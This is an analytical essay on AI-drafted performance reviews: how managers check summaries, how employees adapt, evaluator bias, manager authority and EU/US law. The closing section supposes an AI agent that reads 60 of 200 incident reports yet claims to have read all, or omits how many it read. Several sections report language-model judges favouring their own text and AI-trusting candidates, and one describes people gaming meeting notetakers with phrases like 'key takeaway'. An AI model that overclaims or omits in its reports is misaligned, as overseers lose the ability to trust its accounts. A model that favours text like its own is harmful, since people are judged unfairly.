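Surveys of professionals who use AI-drafted text suggest that "seldom" in the third premise may be too strong. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey of healthcare professionals, the average respondent reported verifying 70% of what the AI drafted. Those who trusted the tools more checked less completely, and those who had seen errors checked more. The survey could not distinguish people who skipped the safe passages from people who had become careless. Unlike most managers, clinicians can usually compare the draft with their own memory, because they were in the room with the patient.

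The evidence suggests that people check only some of what they read, and that they check more when they have reason to expect an error or dislike the conclusion. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, managers accepted high ratings at face value regardless of how much control they had over the algorithm. Managers are therefore probably least likely to check a flattering summary.

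## What gets rewarded, and how employees adapt

If managers are least likely to check a flattering summary, employees have good reason to seek one. The fourth premise is that rewards depend on the summary and that employees adapt to it. The claim about rewards needs little new evidence, because appraisals already influence pay and promotion, and appraisals that start from an AI summary probably will too.

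*AI Can Evaluate Staff. Should It?* (Sweeney, 2026) describes how Tailor Brands, a company that helps people set up small businesses, evaluates its customer support employees. Managers used to read some of the dozens of tickets these employees created each week. Now an AI system scores every ticket daily and summarises the results, and managers typically open each employee's highest- and lowest-scoring tickets. That is more checking than many managers do. It would catch a wildly wrong score, but a manager who opens only the extremes never sees a ticket that the system mistakenly scored as average.

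Some companies have also begun to reward things that are easy to count. Of the 200 Singapore leaders in the monday.com survey, AsiaOne reports, 87% had changed how they evaluate staff. Among those, 75% now reward how often an employee uses AI, while 63% give more weight to critical thinking. Software can log how often someone opens a chatbot, but it doesn't log how often they notice that the chatbot is wrong. Even monday.com's regional head, Chris Jordan, thinks rewarding frequent use just leaves managers with more AI output to check.

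### Ten units of effort

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out a standard economic model of how employees adapt to rewards. It covers jobs with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A bonus for one task makes an employee work harder at it but, if their time and energy are limited, also draws effort away from the other tasks. An employer who can measure only part of a job may therefore lose value by rewarding that part more strongly. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why firms often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and employees who respond to incentives.

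Suppose that the support engineer has ten units of effort a month. He spends *a* units on visible work, such as closing tickets, and *b* units on mentoring new colleagues. Each extra unit on a task adds less than the one before, so let the value to the company be:

value = √a + √b

An even split of 5 and 5 is best, and gives a value of 4.47. Mentoring leaves few traces in tickets and messages, however, so suppose that the AI summary gives it only a quarter of its proper weight:

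score = √a + ¼√b

If the engineer cares only about his score, he will move effort to visible work until a little more effort on either task would raise his score by the same amount. That happens when 1/(2√a) equals ¼ × 1/(2√b), so *a* is 16 times *b*. He then spends about 9.4 units on visible work and 0.6 on mentoring. Although the summary would still match the record, his score rises from 2.80 to 3.26, or 17%, while the real value of his work falls from 4.47 to 3.84, or 14%.

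The size of the loss depends on how badly the summary undervalues mentoring. The changes in this table are relative to an even split:

| Weight of mentoring in the summary | Effort on visible work and mentoring | Change in score | Change in real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5.0 and 5.0 | none | none |
| Half | 8.0 and 2.0 | +5% | −5% |
| A quarter | 9.4 and 0.6 | +17% | −14% |
| None | 10.0 and 0.0 | +41% | −29% |

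A summary can be somewhat wrong about the importance of mentoring without doing much damage. The loss also shrinks if the employee cares about more than his score. An engineer who cares equally about the score and the real value would still spend 2.8 units on mentoring, and the value of his work would fall by only about 3%. The example leaves out that many people like helping colleagues.

The square roots and weights are invented, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't predict what would happen in a real company. The direction of the result and the remedies it implies depend less on these choices. In the model, an employer that can't improve its measure of mentoring would do better to tie weaker rewards to the score, or to split the two kinds of work into separate jobs so that a strong incentive for one doesn't draw effort away from the other.

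### How people present themselves to an AI

Social scientists use "reactivity" to mean a change in behaviour caused by being measured or described. The engineer's move away from mentoring is one kind, and doing the same work but describing it differently is another.

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 people, most of them online participants who submitted an application or imagined submitting one. People who expected an AI to assess them stressed their analytical traits and played down their intuition. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

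In one study, participants rated from 1 to 7 how analytically they approach tasks. The average was 5.42 among people who expected no assessment, 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor, and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. So people also adjust their answers for human assessors, but the shift was more than twice as large for an AI. If a hypothetical employer accepted only candidates who scored above 6, 27% of the participants would have qualified only if an AI had assessed them. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns.

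In another study, almost 1,800 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranking decided whether they could join a research pool. The typical person who expected a human assessor mixed the two kinds evenly, while those who expected an algorithm ranked the analytical ones higher by a small but reliable margin.

Most companies that use AI in reviews say that a human makes the final decision, and Goergen and colleagues tested that arrangement too. They repeated the ranking task with about 2,300 people and told a third of them that an AI would assess the early stages and a human would decide at the end. This group described itself as less analytical than those who expected only an AI, but more analytical than those who expected only a human. A manager who reviews the AI's work may therefore reduce the adaptation without removing it.

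People adapted to what they imagined an AI would value. When the researchers asked participants to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the participants described themselves much as they would have to a human. In an exploratory analysis, people who expected an AI to assess them also described themselves as less creative and less concerned about ethical and social issues. An employer looking for those qualities would get a worse picture of its applicants, even if its AI gave the qualities a lot of weight.

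A job applicant is assessed once and has to guess what the assessor rewards. The support engineer could read his digest every month, if his company lets him see it, and compare what it mentions with what he did. He would probably drop some false beliefs about the tool and learn some true ones, and so adapt to it more effectively. None of the twelve studies followed people long enough to observe this.

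### How hard people work for an AI grader

Work takes more effort to change than a self-description. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs of daily life. They told about half the participants that ChatGPT would grade the captions, and the rest that a graduate student would. Each caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned a dollar. Participants competed only against others with the same kind of grader, so expecting a lenient grader gave them no reason to work less. Both kinds of grader later scored every caption out of 9.

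| Average per caption | Expected a human grader | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Writing time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Share with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from the human graders | 4.97 | 5.07 |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |

People who expected ChatGPT wrote more in less time and pasted text about twice as often. Pasting suggests outside help, such as from another chatbot, but doesn't prove it.

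The evidence that the captions got worse is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. Human graders gave slightly higher marks to captions written for ChatGPT, while ChatGPT gave them lower marks. Almog and colleagues found lower quality from both kinds of grader only after adjusting for length. That adjustment is debatable, because expecting an AI led people to write longer captions, and extra length can add detail that a reader wants. The experiment does show that people put less care into captions of a given length when they expected an AI. Writing more with less care would make sense for an employee whose digest counts tickets and messages.

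The experiment also shows why employers might accept such a change. Three graduate students spent an average of 54 hours each grading the captions, which cost $6,480 in total. Grading with ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day of a researcher's time to write the program.

Whether people put less effort into work that an AI will evaluate seems to depend on their motivation. *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,491 volunteers to write messages to raise money for a food bank. Those who cared less about food shortages spent 12% to 14% less time on their message if they expected an AI rather than a human to evaluate it. Those who cared more spent as much time either way. Paying for quality made people write for longer overall but did not close the gap in time between AI and human evaluation.

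The volunteers rated the AI as much worse at recognising a good message, and this belief accounted for about a quarter of the lost effort. Abel and colleagues also told one group, truthfully, that the AI had instructions to judge how sympathetic and relatable a message was. That group believed it but didn't work any harder. Correcting people's beliefs about an AI's criteria may therefore change how they describe themselves, as in the ranking task, without restoring their effort.

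Without performance pay, the less committed volunteers also spent 16% less time on an optional extra, writing hashtags for the campaign, if they expected an AI evaluator. Companies depend on a lot of optional work, such as mentoring. The closest evidence on mentoring comes from an experiment in TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024). About 1,000 gig workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated half of them, chosen at random, and a person did the same for the rest. Afterwards, the researchers invited everyone to give advice to others who would do the task. The workers under the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice, and their advice was worse, although their slogans were about as good.

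The multitask model doesn't fully explain this result. The workers had already finished the slogans, so giving advice no longer took effort away from them. They seem to have wanted to help less. If so, giving mentoring its full weight in the summary might not be enough to bring it back. *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, by Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, bases that explanation on five studies with 3,153 people. In one study, people read about a manager who used an algorithm either to evaluate workers or to schedule their shifts. Only evaluation reduced their willingness to help, and it did so even though a human manager was involved. A field survey by the same researchers found a weaker effect where workers regularly met each other, so an office team has some protection.

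### When AI evaluation does no harm or helps

Other experiments found no loss of motivation. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) had 382 people do repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or both. The AI gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but workers were as motivated as under a human manager and thought their treatment just as fair. They apparently reacted less emotionally to a low rating from an AI. This is good for output but possibly bad for oversight, because complaints are one way a company learns its ratings are wrong.

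Reactions may also depend on whom employees expect a human manager to favour. According to the Kelley School of Business at Indiana University, Sauciuc, Brown and Burke ran two experiments on this, one with 700 participants and the other with 539 observations. Participants from underrepresented minority groups put in more effort when an AI evaluated them than when a manager did. Sweeney reports that this happened after negative evaluations and that white men reacted the opposite way. The school's article is inconsistent about white men, since it mentions an opposite effect but also quotes Brown as finding "little difference for more traditional employees".

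Burke attributes the pattern to the bias that employees expect, and participants generally thought AI was less biased. Someone who thinks her manager is prejudiced can dismiss a bad rating as unfair, but she may take the same rating from an AI as a reason to improve. This benefits people whom managers have treated unfairly, but it depends on the belief that AI is less biased, and the study did not test whether that is true. If the AI were biased too, these employees would be working harder to meet an unfair standard.

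### What AI evaluators favour

Employees who learn what an AI evaluator rewards may find that it favours text written by AI. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, had several language models write new versions, and asked each model to choose between its own version and the human one. Most models strongly favoured their own text, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. The major models scored between 67% and 82% on a measure where zero means no preference.

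Xu and colleagues then used real résumés to simulate hiring in 24 occupations. When the same model wrote and evaluated a résumé, the candidate was 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than an equally qualified candidate with a human-written résumé. In actual hiring, a human recruiter at a later stage might undo some of this advantage. Models were less consistent in preferring their own text to other models' text. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own text to that of a Meta model, while GPT-4o showed no consistent preference.

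Models may also favour summaries written by AI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, asked nine models to compare human and AI summaries, each about 100 words long, of the same articles. The models rarely chose the human summary. Eight of them chose the AI summary more often the more its wording differed from the human one. The models were small, with at most about 12 billion parameters, and no human judges compared the summaries, so some of the AI summaries may have been better.

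An evaluator can also favour certain opinions. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the self-introductions of 566 real résumés in four ways. The first expressed trust in AI. The second was sceptical, stressing verification and human oversight in a professional tone. The third was neutral and treated AI as an ordinary tool, and the fourth did not mention AI. Seven models then chose between versions of the same person's résumé.

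The sceptical version lost to each of the others, on average, with every model. For four of the models, the table shows the percentage of comparisons the sceptical version lost minus the percentage it won. It also includes a more realistic test, in which the models compared different candidates for the same kind of job.

| Model | Lost to trust in AI, same person | Lost to no mention of AI, same person | Lost to trust in AI, different people | Lost to no mention of AI, different people |
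|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.7 | 12.9 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 55.7 | 58.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 45.2 | 61.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 42.0 | 6.2 | 19.4 | 3.9 |

For GPT-4o, 80.7 means that it chose the résumé expressing trust in AI about 90 times in 100, if there were no ties. For most models, the effect nearly vanishes when the candidates' qualifications differ, so a sceptic with better experience would usually still win. The effect could matter more in calibration meetings, where leaders often have to distinguish between people with similar records.

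Some preference for people who know AI tools is reasonable, but several models also placed the sceptical version well below the one that never mentioned AI. The sceptical version described a useful skill, since somebody has to check what AI tools produce. An employee who saw this pattern would learn to write "used AI to complete the analysis" and leave out the day he spent finding its mistakes.

Instructions to ignore attitudes to AI did not reliably help. With such an instruction, GPT-4o's preference for the AI-trusting version over the sceptical one fell from 80.7 to 58.8, but its preference for the version that never mentioned AI over the sceptical one rose from 12.9 to 81.6. Xu and colleagues had more success reducing models' preference for their own writing. They cut it by between 17% and 63%, either by telling the models to ignore who or what had written a résumé or by combining several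 models' votes.

The second half of the paper by Mao and colleagues is much weaker evidence, because it contains no real people. GPT-4o played every member of five-person company boards that voted on business proposals, some of which had a fatal flaw. Boards of AI-trusting members approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals and boards of sceptics approved 14.9%, while both kinds of board approved 97.5% of the sound ones. The paper presents this as a loop in which AI screening selects people who then hand more decisions to AI. But the sceptics' prompt told GPT-4o to treat human oversight as non-negotiable and to advocate manual verification. The votes mostly reflect how GPT-4o acts out those instructions, and real directors who like AI may still read a proposal carefully.

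### Self-assessments that AI writes and AI summarises

At Citi, employees and managers can both draft with AI. Nobody appears to have tested how the content changes when both do, but there is evidence on parts of the process.

Managers give self-assessments some weight, judging by the year when a software fault hid them at a financial company. Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser report in *Can Gender and Race Dynamics in Performance Appraisals Be Disrupted?* that women of colour had given themselves the lowest ratings, and that those without an employment history seemed to benefit when managers couldn't see these ratings. The overall gaps by gender and race did not change. The uniform confidence that Dellarocas warns about in AI drafts might help people who undersell themselves, but managers could no longer tell whether the confidence was the employee's own.

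An employee who writes his own text could be at a disadvantage if the AI summarising it favours text like its own. The résumé experiments tested choices between documents, though, and a tool that summarises one employee at a time makes no such choice. The bias might affect how prominently the tool presents his work, or it might have no effect. A company could test this by comparing the tool's summaries of human-written and AI-written versions of the same self-assessment.

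Employees can also deliberately tailor what they say or write to the summariser. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, call this AI summarization optimization, by analogy with the tricks websites use to rank higher in search engines. They expect people in meetings to repeat their points, speak early and use phrases such as "key takeaway", which match headings that notetaking software often uses in its summaries. They don't measure how common this is or how well it works. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies that give the idea some support, in which adding a short phrase such as "solution:" to a text swayed AI judges.

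If the support engineer wrote "Key outcome: found the cause of the recurring fault, and the customer stayed" in his last ticket, the digest would be more likely to mention that outcome, and his manager would have a more accurate picture of his work in March. But a colleague could write the same sentence about a trivial repair, so after a few months the digest might show who had learned to write such sentences.

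### When the company wants employees to adapt

Companies use appraisals partly to change what people do, so a good measure is not flawed just because employees adapt to it. In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, the employees who collected more money after AI feedback were adapting to the system's criteria for a good call, as the company wanted. In the mentoring example, an engineer who cares only about his score chooses the even split if the summary gives mentoring its full weight.

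Human managers also overlook mentoring, and an employee can learn what his manager notices. Suppose the engineer's manager gave mentoring a tenth of its proper weight before the company bought the tool. Switching to a summary that gives it a quarter of its proper weight would raise the real value of his work by about 11%, even though he would still be working toward a bad measure. The tool is more dangerous where managers differ, because some of them will value mentoring and keep their teams doing it. If they all receive summaries with the same weights, employees across the company have the same reason to stop mentoring.

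Goergen and colleagues advise companies to tell people exactly what their AI evaluates, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*. This is good advice when people underestimate the tool, as many participants in their studies may have. It would backfire in the mentoring example, where knowing the weights would lead the engineer to stop mentoring sooner. A company therefore has to check whether the tool rewards the right things before telling staff what it evaluates.

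The company also has to repeat the check later, since a measure that starts out accurate can stop being accurate once people adapt to it. The same article recommends regular audits of whether candidates' answers are becoming more alike. For employees, the company could ask new hires every few months who had helped them, and compare their answers with the digests. If the new hires name people whose digests never mention mentoring, the tool is missing that work. If they name fewer people each time, employees may have stopped mentoring.

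## Who decides when the manager signs

The fifth premise is that the manager keeps the right to decide while the intermediary determines much of the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes the same split between people. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have the right to overrule a board but limited control over it. The board may defer to the top executives, who often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

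Information separates the two. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, because she might choose something worse without knowing the facts. She then does best to rubber-stamp his proposal, which gives him real authority.

The support engineer's manager is in that position when she signs his review. She can change his 2 to a 5, but if she has read only the digest, she has no reason to think a 5 is more accurate.

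It is less clear who gains the authority she loses. In the model, the subordinate steers the boss towards projects that suit him, but a language model has no career to advance. The authority may go to the vendor that designed the digest, the HR team that chose its sources, or colleagues who have learned to write for it. It may also go to nobody. If the ticket count comes first only because the software tends to open with numbers, the outcome depends on an order that nobody chose.

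### How much checking is worth the effort

Aghion and Tirole don't assume that the boss stays ignorant. She chooses how hard to look, and her expected benefit is:

benefit = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − cost of looking

The best decision is worth *B* to the manager, and *E* is the probability that she identifies it herself. If she doesn't, she follows the subordinate, who has a proposal with probability *e*. His proposal is worth α*B* to her. She looks harder until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − α*e*)*B*, her expected gain from knowing the best decision.

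A digest always arrives, so set *e* at 1. Suppose also that the cost of looking is ½*BE*², so that each further check costs more than the last. She then checks a share 1 − α of the reviews, and half that share if checking costs twice as much. These numbers are invented, but they show how the pieces fit together:

| Value of following the digest, compared with the best decision | Reviews checked | Value lost through errors | Reviews checked if checking costs double | Value lost through errors |
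|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 10% | 18% |
| 95% | 5% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

When the AI summary is better, the manager checks it less and the outcome follows it more often, but she also loses less by not checking. The fifth premise can therefore be true of a company whose appraisals are mostly good, and a manager who signs without checking isn't necessarily careless.

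The table is too optimistic because of two assumptions in the model. First, the manager knows how good the digest is. If she believes it is worth 95% of the best decision but it is really worth 50%, she checks 5% of reviews and loses almost half the value. Second, the model uses the digest's average value. A digest that is right about 19 employees and useless about the twentieth is worth 95% on average, so she has good reason to check rarely, even though the support engineer may be the employee about whom it is useless.

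Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates even when the boss keeps the right to decide. One is that the boss has too many subordinates. Another is urgency, because a boss with little time investigates only superficially. Their examples are company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only once the document is finished, and then usually have to approve it. A manager who first looks at the engineer's year when the AI draft arrives, a few days before reviews are due, has the same problem.

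They also argue that some overload is good for a firm, because subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they expect less interference. That may be true of the support engineer, but the software that summarises his work doesn't try harder when his manager is busy.

Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule subordinates, adjusted for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal, and looking at whom people in the organisation court. By that second test, notetaking software already has some authority, because some employees say "key takeaway" in meetings for the software's benefit.

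### Management without a manager

Research on algorithmic management began with workers who had little human supervision. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term in a qualitative study of Uber and Lyft drivers. The companies' software assigned rides and evaluated drivers from tracked data. Drivers used online forums to work out how the software behaved, since they had no supervisor to ask.

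*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviewed the research that followed and described three functions of management that algorithms can perform. Algorithms can direct workers by restricting what they can do and recommending what to do next, evaluate them by recording and rating their behaviour, and discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others. The support engineer's digest records his work, and its choice of facts and words comes close to rating it. His manager still decides how to direct and discipline him, but she bases those decisions on the digest.

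These tools are no longer used only for drivers. *AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) cites a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which over 70% of managers said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. The question covered even simple scheduling software, so the figure doesn't show how many managers receive written summaries. Many managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but their most common worries included unclear accountability when a tool is wrong and trouble following its logic. Managers who have both worries have noticed that they don't control every decision they sign.

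The research on drivers applies only partly to offices. A driver whose account the software suspends may have no one to appeal to, while the engineer can tell his manager about the fault in person. That conversation could correct the digest in five minutes, but only if he knows what is in the digest and is willing to dispute it.

### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human nearest to an automated system often absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. In her analogy, the human protects the system as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had switched off, and the pilots had little experience of flying by hand at that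 altitude. They received much of the blame, although reliance on automation had helped leave them unprepared.

Employers' rules put managers in a similar position. At Citi, managers are "fully responsible" for reviews that the bank's software drafts from evidence it gathered itself. If the support engineer challenges his rating, his employer can point to a policy that required his manager to check the draft, and to her signature on the review.

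The comparison with the pilots is limited because they had minutes, while the manager had weeks in which she could have opened the tickets. Some of the blame is fair if checking was feasible, but much less is fair if she had 25 employees and checking would have taken a fifth of her managing time. Blame could also be useful if it made managers check more, but in the simulated hiring experiment described earlier, a reminder of legal responsibility had no significant effect on checking.

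Aghion and Tirole mention a view among legal scholars that courts should hold directors or parent companies more liable for harm when they oversee fewer activities or subordinates, because they then have more real authority. Applying this view to appraisals would divide the blame more sensibly. A manager of six people would bear more of the blame than a manager of 25. When the manager has 25 people, more of the blame would fall on the employer, which decided how many people she would oversee and which tool she would use.

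### When a score is already the decision

European privacy law had to address the difference between formal and real authority in a case about credit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts automated decisions about people. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it covers decisions about an individual that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are unlawful unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024), by the law firm Bristows, notes that this is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

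In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, made it harder for employers to argue that a review is not "solely" automated because a manager signs it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a woman would repay her debts, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by Michalsons, a South African law firm. According to the referring court, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

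The court's reasoning resembles Aghion and Tirole's, because it looked at who controlled the loan decision rather than at the bank's formal authority over it. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains that if the score counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it to the applicant, and the bank could not do so because it didn't have the information.

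It is unclear whether the ruling would cover a written summary. It supports the idea that an employer can't escape Article 22 by adding a signature, and the Amsterdam court had already dismissed Uber's human reviews as symbolic. But an employer's lawyers would stress that the engineer's digest differs from a credit score. A score points in one direction, and anyone can compare it with the bank's decisions. "Replied slowly on two urgent cases" implies no particular rating, so it is hard to show that managers draw strongly on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* shows that the court was also worried about a legal gap between three parties. If the employer both runs the tool and makes the decision, the engineer at least knows whom to ask.

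An employer could use the two-summary experiment described earlier to measure how much its managers rely on the digest. The engineer can't run that experiment, and his employer has little incentive to produce evidence against itself.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a later draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the change.

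### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems whose intended use it classes as "high-risk", including those meant to monitor or evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. These duties address several of the weaknesses in the manager's position. Developers must design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard its output. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell workers about the tool before using it.

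None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for workplace systems. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The law also softened an existing duty. Employers used to have to ensure that staff understood the AI they used, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

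Private employers' tools that are on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. A summariser bought today could stay exempt for years. But vendors often replace the language model inside such products, and a new model can change which facts a summary includes. If replacing the model counts as a significant design change, the exemption would end.

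Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), giving a manager the last word doesn't by itself make a tool low-risk, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. In one example, a ride-hailing company uses software to set drivers' pay. Human oversight "exists formally", but appeals rarely change anything, and the guidelines classify the system as high-risk.

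Exemptions cover narrow procedural tasks, improving work a human has already completed, and preparing an assessment. They don't apply if the system profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. The first three rows of this table come from the Commission's examples, and the last three apply its reasoning to tools like those described earlier.

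| Tool | Status under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly attendance report for managers | Exempt | Only consolidates what employees entered |
| Assistant that polishes a finished promotion report | Exempt | The manager has already decided and given reasons |
| Comparison with average sales that only the employee sees | Not high-risk | Doesn't reach the employer |
| Digest that tells a manager the engineer "replied slowly" | Probably high-risk | Evaluates his performance |
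| AI that gathers evidence and drafts the whole review | Probably high-risk | Produces an evaluation of a particular person |
| Search for examples of his best work | Unclear | Searching can be preparation, but selecting the best examples requires a judgment |

The digest would be easier to exempt if it contained only a list of tickets and dates. The Commission allows software to sort documents into fixed folders but not to label them as more or less useful for the decision, which is close to the difference between organising a record and summarising it. Dellarocas's proposal might still fall under the rules even though it leaves the rating to the manager, because an AI that finds the moments when an employee changed a project's direction has judged which moments mattered.

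The exemption for polishing applies only if the software doesn't change the substance. In the Commission's example, the manager decides and writes her reasons before the AI improves the language, and company policy then requires her to check the result. She needs to check because language models told to fix only the grammar of student essays sometimes changed the meaning. The exemption fits less well when a chatbot turns a manager's rough notes into a draft before she has settled on a rating.

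A general-purpose chatbot can fall under the rules too. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, high-risk uses count as part of a chatbot's purpose if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. A line in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude them. The Commission adds that a company that repurposes a chatbot to appraise staff may itself take on a provider's duties. It published the draft in May 2026, and the guidelines won't bind courts even when final.

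### Platform workers and US rules

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for people who find work through apps. It covers systems that "take or support" decisions about matters such as pay, assignments and promotion, so it would cover an AI summary that a human uses to decide. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review. The directive also protects the people who oversee the software from dismissal or discipline for doing so, which makes it harder to blame them for failures they had little control over. It doesn't cover the support engineer, because his employer isn't a platform.

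In the United States, the answer depends on where the manager works. New York City requires an independent bias audit of hiring and promotion tools that issue "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assist or replace human discretion. A numerical score would fall within that definition more easily than a three-sentence summary, although the summary may influence the manager just as much.

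Illinois's broader definition includes AI that generates content. Employers there must tell employees when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline or dismissal, and must not use it in a way that discriminates. California's civil rights rules cover any computational process that "facilitates" a human decision about an employment benefit, and require employers to keep the related data for four years. Both states' rules would probably cover the digest, but they are meant to prevent discrimination, and the digest's mistake about the engineer has nothing to do with his race, sex or age.

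California's privacy regulations come closest to a test of effective oversight. They give people rights over technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about promotion, pay or dismissal. Human review takes a tool outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who reads only the digest would probably fail the second requirement, but if she also opened the tickets, she would pass and the rules would not cover the digest.

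| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Would the engineer's digest count? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Only if the outcome depends heavily on it |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | Probably |
| Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 | Yes, if he were a platform worker |
| New York City audit law | Enforced since July 2023 | Doubtful without a score or recommendation |
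| Illinois Human Rights Act | AI rules in force since 1 January 2026 | Probably |
| California civil rights rules | In force since 1 October 2025 | Probably |
| California privacy regulations | Employers must comply by 1 January 2027 | Only if the manager doesn't examine other evidence |

Lawmakers have mostly written these rules for scores and recommendations, though the broadest definitions also cover written summaries. Of the rules already in force, only Article 22 would give the engineer's manager a legal reason to check a summary against its sources, and only if a court decided that the summary amounted to the decision.

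### When AI gives the manager more control

The fifth premise holds only if managers had real authority to lose. A manager who read 2% of the record depended on whichever colleagues spoke to her and on how well the engineer described himself. She was already signing for judgments that other people had largely made. AI could leave her with more control if it made the rest of the record easy to consult. She could ask what he spent most of March on and see the tickets about the fault within seconds.

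Aghion and Tirole's model supports this argument up to a point. When learning the facts takes less work, the boss learns more of them and overrules more often. But AI also improves the account she gets without checking, which gives her less reason to check. Suppose relying on the old accounts gave her 50% of the value of the best decision, and she checked half of them. If AI summaries raised that value to 80% and halved the work of checking, she would check only 40%. The work would have to fall by 60% for her to check as often as before. She is still better off, even though she makes fewer of the decisions herself, because the value she loses through errors falls from 25% to 12%.

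Employees may also respond badly to a boss who knows more. In the model, a subordinate puts less effort into finding good ideas when his boss is likely to overrule him, and if their aims differ enough, he withholds information that would help her overrule him. The workers in the Chinese phone factory hid better methods from managers for similar reasons. When their aims agree, the subordinate has reason to share information instead. The support engineer would gladly help his manager find the tickets about the fault, because the more she knows about his work in March, the better he looks.

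All of this is theory and needs testing in a real workplace. Researchers could give some managers a finished digest and others a tool for searching the record, then compare how often each group changes a rating and whether the changes are right. Much would depend on what the search returns. A manager who asks about March and gets another AI summary still has only the AI's account to go on, whereas reading the customer's messages would give her a basis for overruling the digest.

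## What AI agents say about their own work, and whether supervisors catch the errors

A manager who doubts an AI summary of the support engineer's month can ask him what it left out. An AI agent, by contrast, usually reports on its own work, and its final report is often all that anyone reads. But the software also records every command the agent ran and every file it opened, so researchers can compare the report with that record line by line. Nobody appears to have checked AI summaries of employees this way.

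### Overclaim, omission and admission

Suppose the support engineer's manager asks an AI agent to read 200 old incident reports and find any earlier case of the customer's fault. It opens 60 of them, finds nothing and stops. It could report this in three ways:

| Kind of report | Example | What the manager would think |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaim | "I read all 200 incident reports and found no earlier case." | The fault is new |
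| Omission | "I reviewed the incident reports and found no earlier case." | The fault is probably new |
| Admission | "I read 60 of the 200 reports and found no earlier case in those." | Somebody has to read the other 140 |

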